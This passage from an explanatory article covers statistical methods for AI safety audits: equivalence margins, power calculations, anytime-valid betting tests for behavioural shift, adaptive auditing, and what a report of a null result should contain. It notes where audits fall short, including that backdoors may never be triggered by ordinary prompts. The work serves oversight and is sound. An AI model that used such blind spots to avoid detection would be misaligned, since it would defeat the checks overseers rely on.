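| 300 | 0.51 | 0.455–0.565 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.480–0.540 | Not detected, and negligible if present |
| 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.506–0.524 | Detected, but negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.530–0.590 | Detected, and possibly important |

With 300 sentences, no result could have shown that the effect was negligible, because the interval is wider than the regulator's range. If the true AUC is exactly 0.5, the auditor needs about 1,140 sentences for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible.

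A statistically significant effect can be negligible, as in the table's third row. When Ferrara asked models whether their activations had changed, their answers had a significant advantage over chance, but it would be enough to order less than one extra pair in a thousand correctly. He does not count this as a detection.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies equivalence tests to the software that surrounds a language model, such as software that lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Its margin is two percentage points, the smallest difference the researchers thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Four of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. On a benchmark of social bias, one kind of software lowered the score by 0.21 points, with a 90% interval from a drop of 0.72 to a gain of 0.31. Another lowered it by 7.55 points, far outside the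 margin.

A bound can fail if the researcher counts the wrong units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a bound of 0.4 standard deviations on one effect, based on 195 probe measurements with a minimum detectable effect of 0.335. But those measurements came from only 75 prompts. If the prompts are the independent units, the square-root rule raises the minimum detectable effect to about 0.54. The researchers therefore dropped the bound but kept the statement that they had not detected an effect.

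### Audits that can stop early

An auditor who pays for every test wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But she cannot recalculate an ordinary p-value after each test and stop when it falls below 5%, because it will eventually fall below 5% even when there is no signal.

An auditor can check her results after every question and still keep her error guarantee by betting. Suppose she wants to know whether a model fails more than 10% of a certain type of question. She starts with one unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 3 after each failure, and multiplies it by 7/9 after each success. Each multiplier is the probability of that result under a 30% failure rate divided by its probability under a 10% rate. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so she cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at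 most 1/20. Reporting a problem as soon as she has 20 units therefore limits her chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the model failed the first three questions, she would have 27 units and could report a problem then.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such bets to check whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier version. The researchers send each prompt to both versions and score the answers, for example for toxicity. They choose the bets with a small neural network trained on the earlier scores. The auditor can set a tolerance, so that the null hypothesis covers any change up to that size. In one experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from Meta's chat model Llama 3. With up to 2,000 prompts and zero tolerance, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time. When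 they compared unchanged models with themselves, it gave false alarms less than 5% of the time.

If a change exceeds the tolerance and the network learns quickly enough, the test is certain to detect it eventually, but there is no limit on how long this may take. The test stops only when it rejects the null hypothesis, so if it is still running, it may need more data or there may be nothing to find. Low winnings do not distinguish between these possibilities, because the network may not yet have learned what to bet on. The auditor needs to know the test's power at the number of prompts she has reached. If it was 80% for the smallest change that matters, she can use the corresponding row of the odds table. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

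The auditor can also state a bound before the test stops. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes intervals that, with 95% probability, contain the true value at every point in the audit, however often she looks. This flexibility can reduce power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example in which an ordinary test has 91% power with 100 observations, while a popular sequential test has only 79% by the same point, even if it uses the correct effect size for its bets.

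*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for a model to pass. The auditor looks for a group of inputs on which the model's accuracy is below a target, using earlier results to choose each test. She tests two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no such group makes up at least 5% of all inputs, and rejecting it shows that the model has a weakness. The auditor's null is that her search will settle on such a group within a budget of m tests, and rejecting it means the model has passed this audit. If she can reject neither, the result is inconclusive.

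Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no valid test of the auditor's null has power above its false-alarm rate, because the search could still succeed later. An auditor who stops early without finding a weakness therefore cannot report a pass. Even a pass after the full budget may mean little if she searched badly. In simulations where the model was worse at chemistry, auditors who did not adapt their search often passed it. A pass shows that the model has no such weakness only if the search is sure to find any that exists eventually, and only as the budget becomes very large.

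### Does this make every clean audit worthless?

For relatively common harms, such as those at the 1% rate that Kaur considers, a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence of a lower rate. Even a single harmful answer would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers. For rare harms, auditors may object that hardly any clean audit will look useful if they have to state their power, and they are partly right.

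Kaur also shows how to decide whether a null result is strong enough to act on. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, the null result has to reduce them by a factor of 100, which requires about 99% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the starting probability is 10%, about 91% power is enough.

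The number of clean prompts an auditor needs depends on how rare the harm is. If the safe model's harm rate is half the unsafe model's, lowering the odds that a model is unsafe from even to 1 to 100 takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Existing suites could be extended to 915 prompts, but 92,097 may be too expensive. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of demanding larger benchmarks. A clean result on 520 prompts still gives an upper limit on the harm rate by the rule of three, which an auditor can report without further testing.

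### Who should choose the smallest effect that matters?

A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to set a high margin, meaning the largest effect that counts as negligible, while a critic has a reason to set a very low one. Tomek and colleagues point out that the right margin depends on the consequences of acting on the result, so researchers should state and justify their choice openly. Hoenig and Heisey add that in matters of public safety, avoiding a missed harm may be more important than avoiding a false alarm. This suggests that whoever is responsible for protecting the people at risk, such as a regulator, should choose the margin before the audit. The auditor can advise on how much data each margin would require.

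Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue against fixed margins because researchers can rarely justify them objectively. They propose reporting the smallest upper limit the data support at a chosen confidence level, which each decision maker could use to bound the losses from a decision. Critics reply that a margin calculated from the data automatically passes its own test, so passing is uninformative. Koobs and Koning answer that the limit is useful whether or not anyone treats it as a test.

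After a null result, an auditor can report the largest effect the test has not ruled out and compare this limit with an equivalence margin set beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had no such margins, so it claims only to rule out effects larger than its limits, not to show equivalence. It treats one result as inconclusive because the limit was as wide as 0.427 standard deviations.

### What a report of a null should contain

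Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. According to the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

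The table shows what the auditor with 1,000 sentences could report if a regulator had set the margin at 0.05 and the auditor had planted signals of that size as positive controls.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property, smallest effect that matters, and who chose it | Gender information; a true AUC of 0.55 or more, or 0.45 or less; chosen by the regulator before the audit |
| Number and source of independent items | 1,000 held-out sentences, 500 per class, from one source, without duplicates |
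| Test, threshold and stopping rule | One AUC test; threshold 0.530; no early stopping |
| False-alarm rate | 5%, checked with shuffled labels |
| Result and interval | AUC 0.51; 90% interval 0.480–0.540 |
| Power for the named effect | 86% for a true AUC of 0.55 |
| Positive controls | Detected 17 of 20 planted signals of that size |
| What the audit did not cover | Other layers, nonlinear probes, other kinds of text |
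| Conclusion | On similar text, this probe's AUC is within the regulator's bounds |

If the regulator had set the margin at 0.02 instead, the same reading would have been inconclusive, because the interval extends to 0.540.
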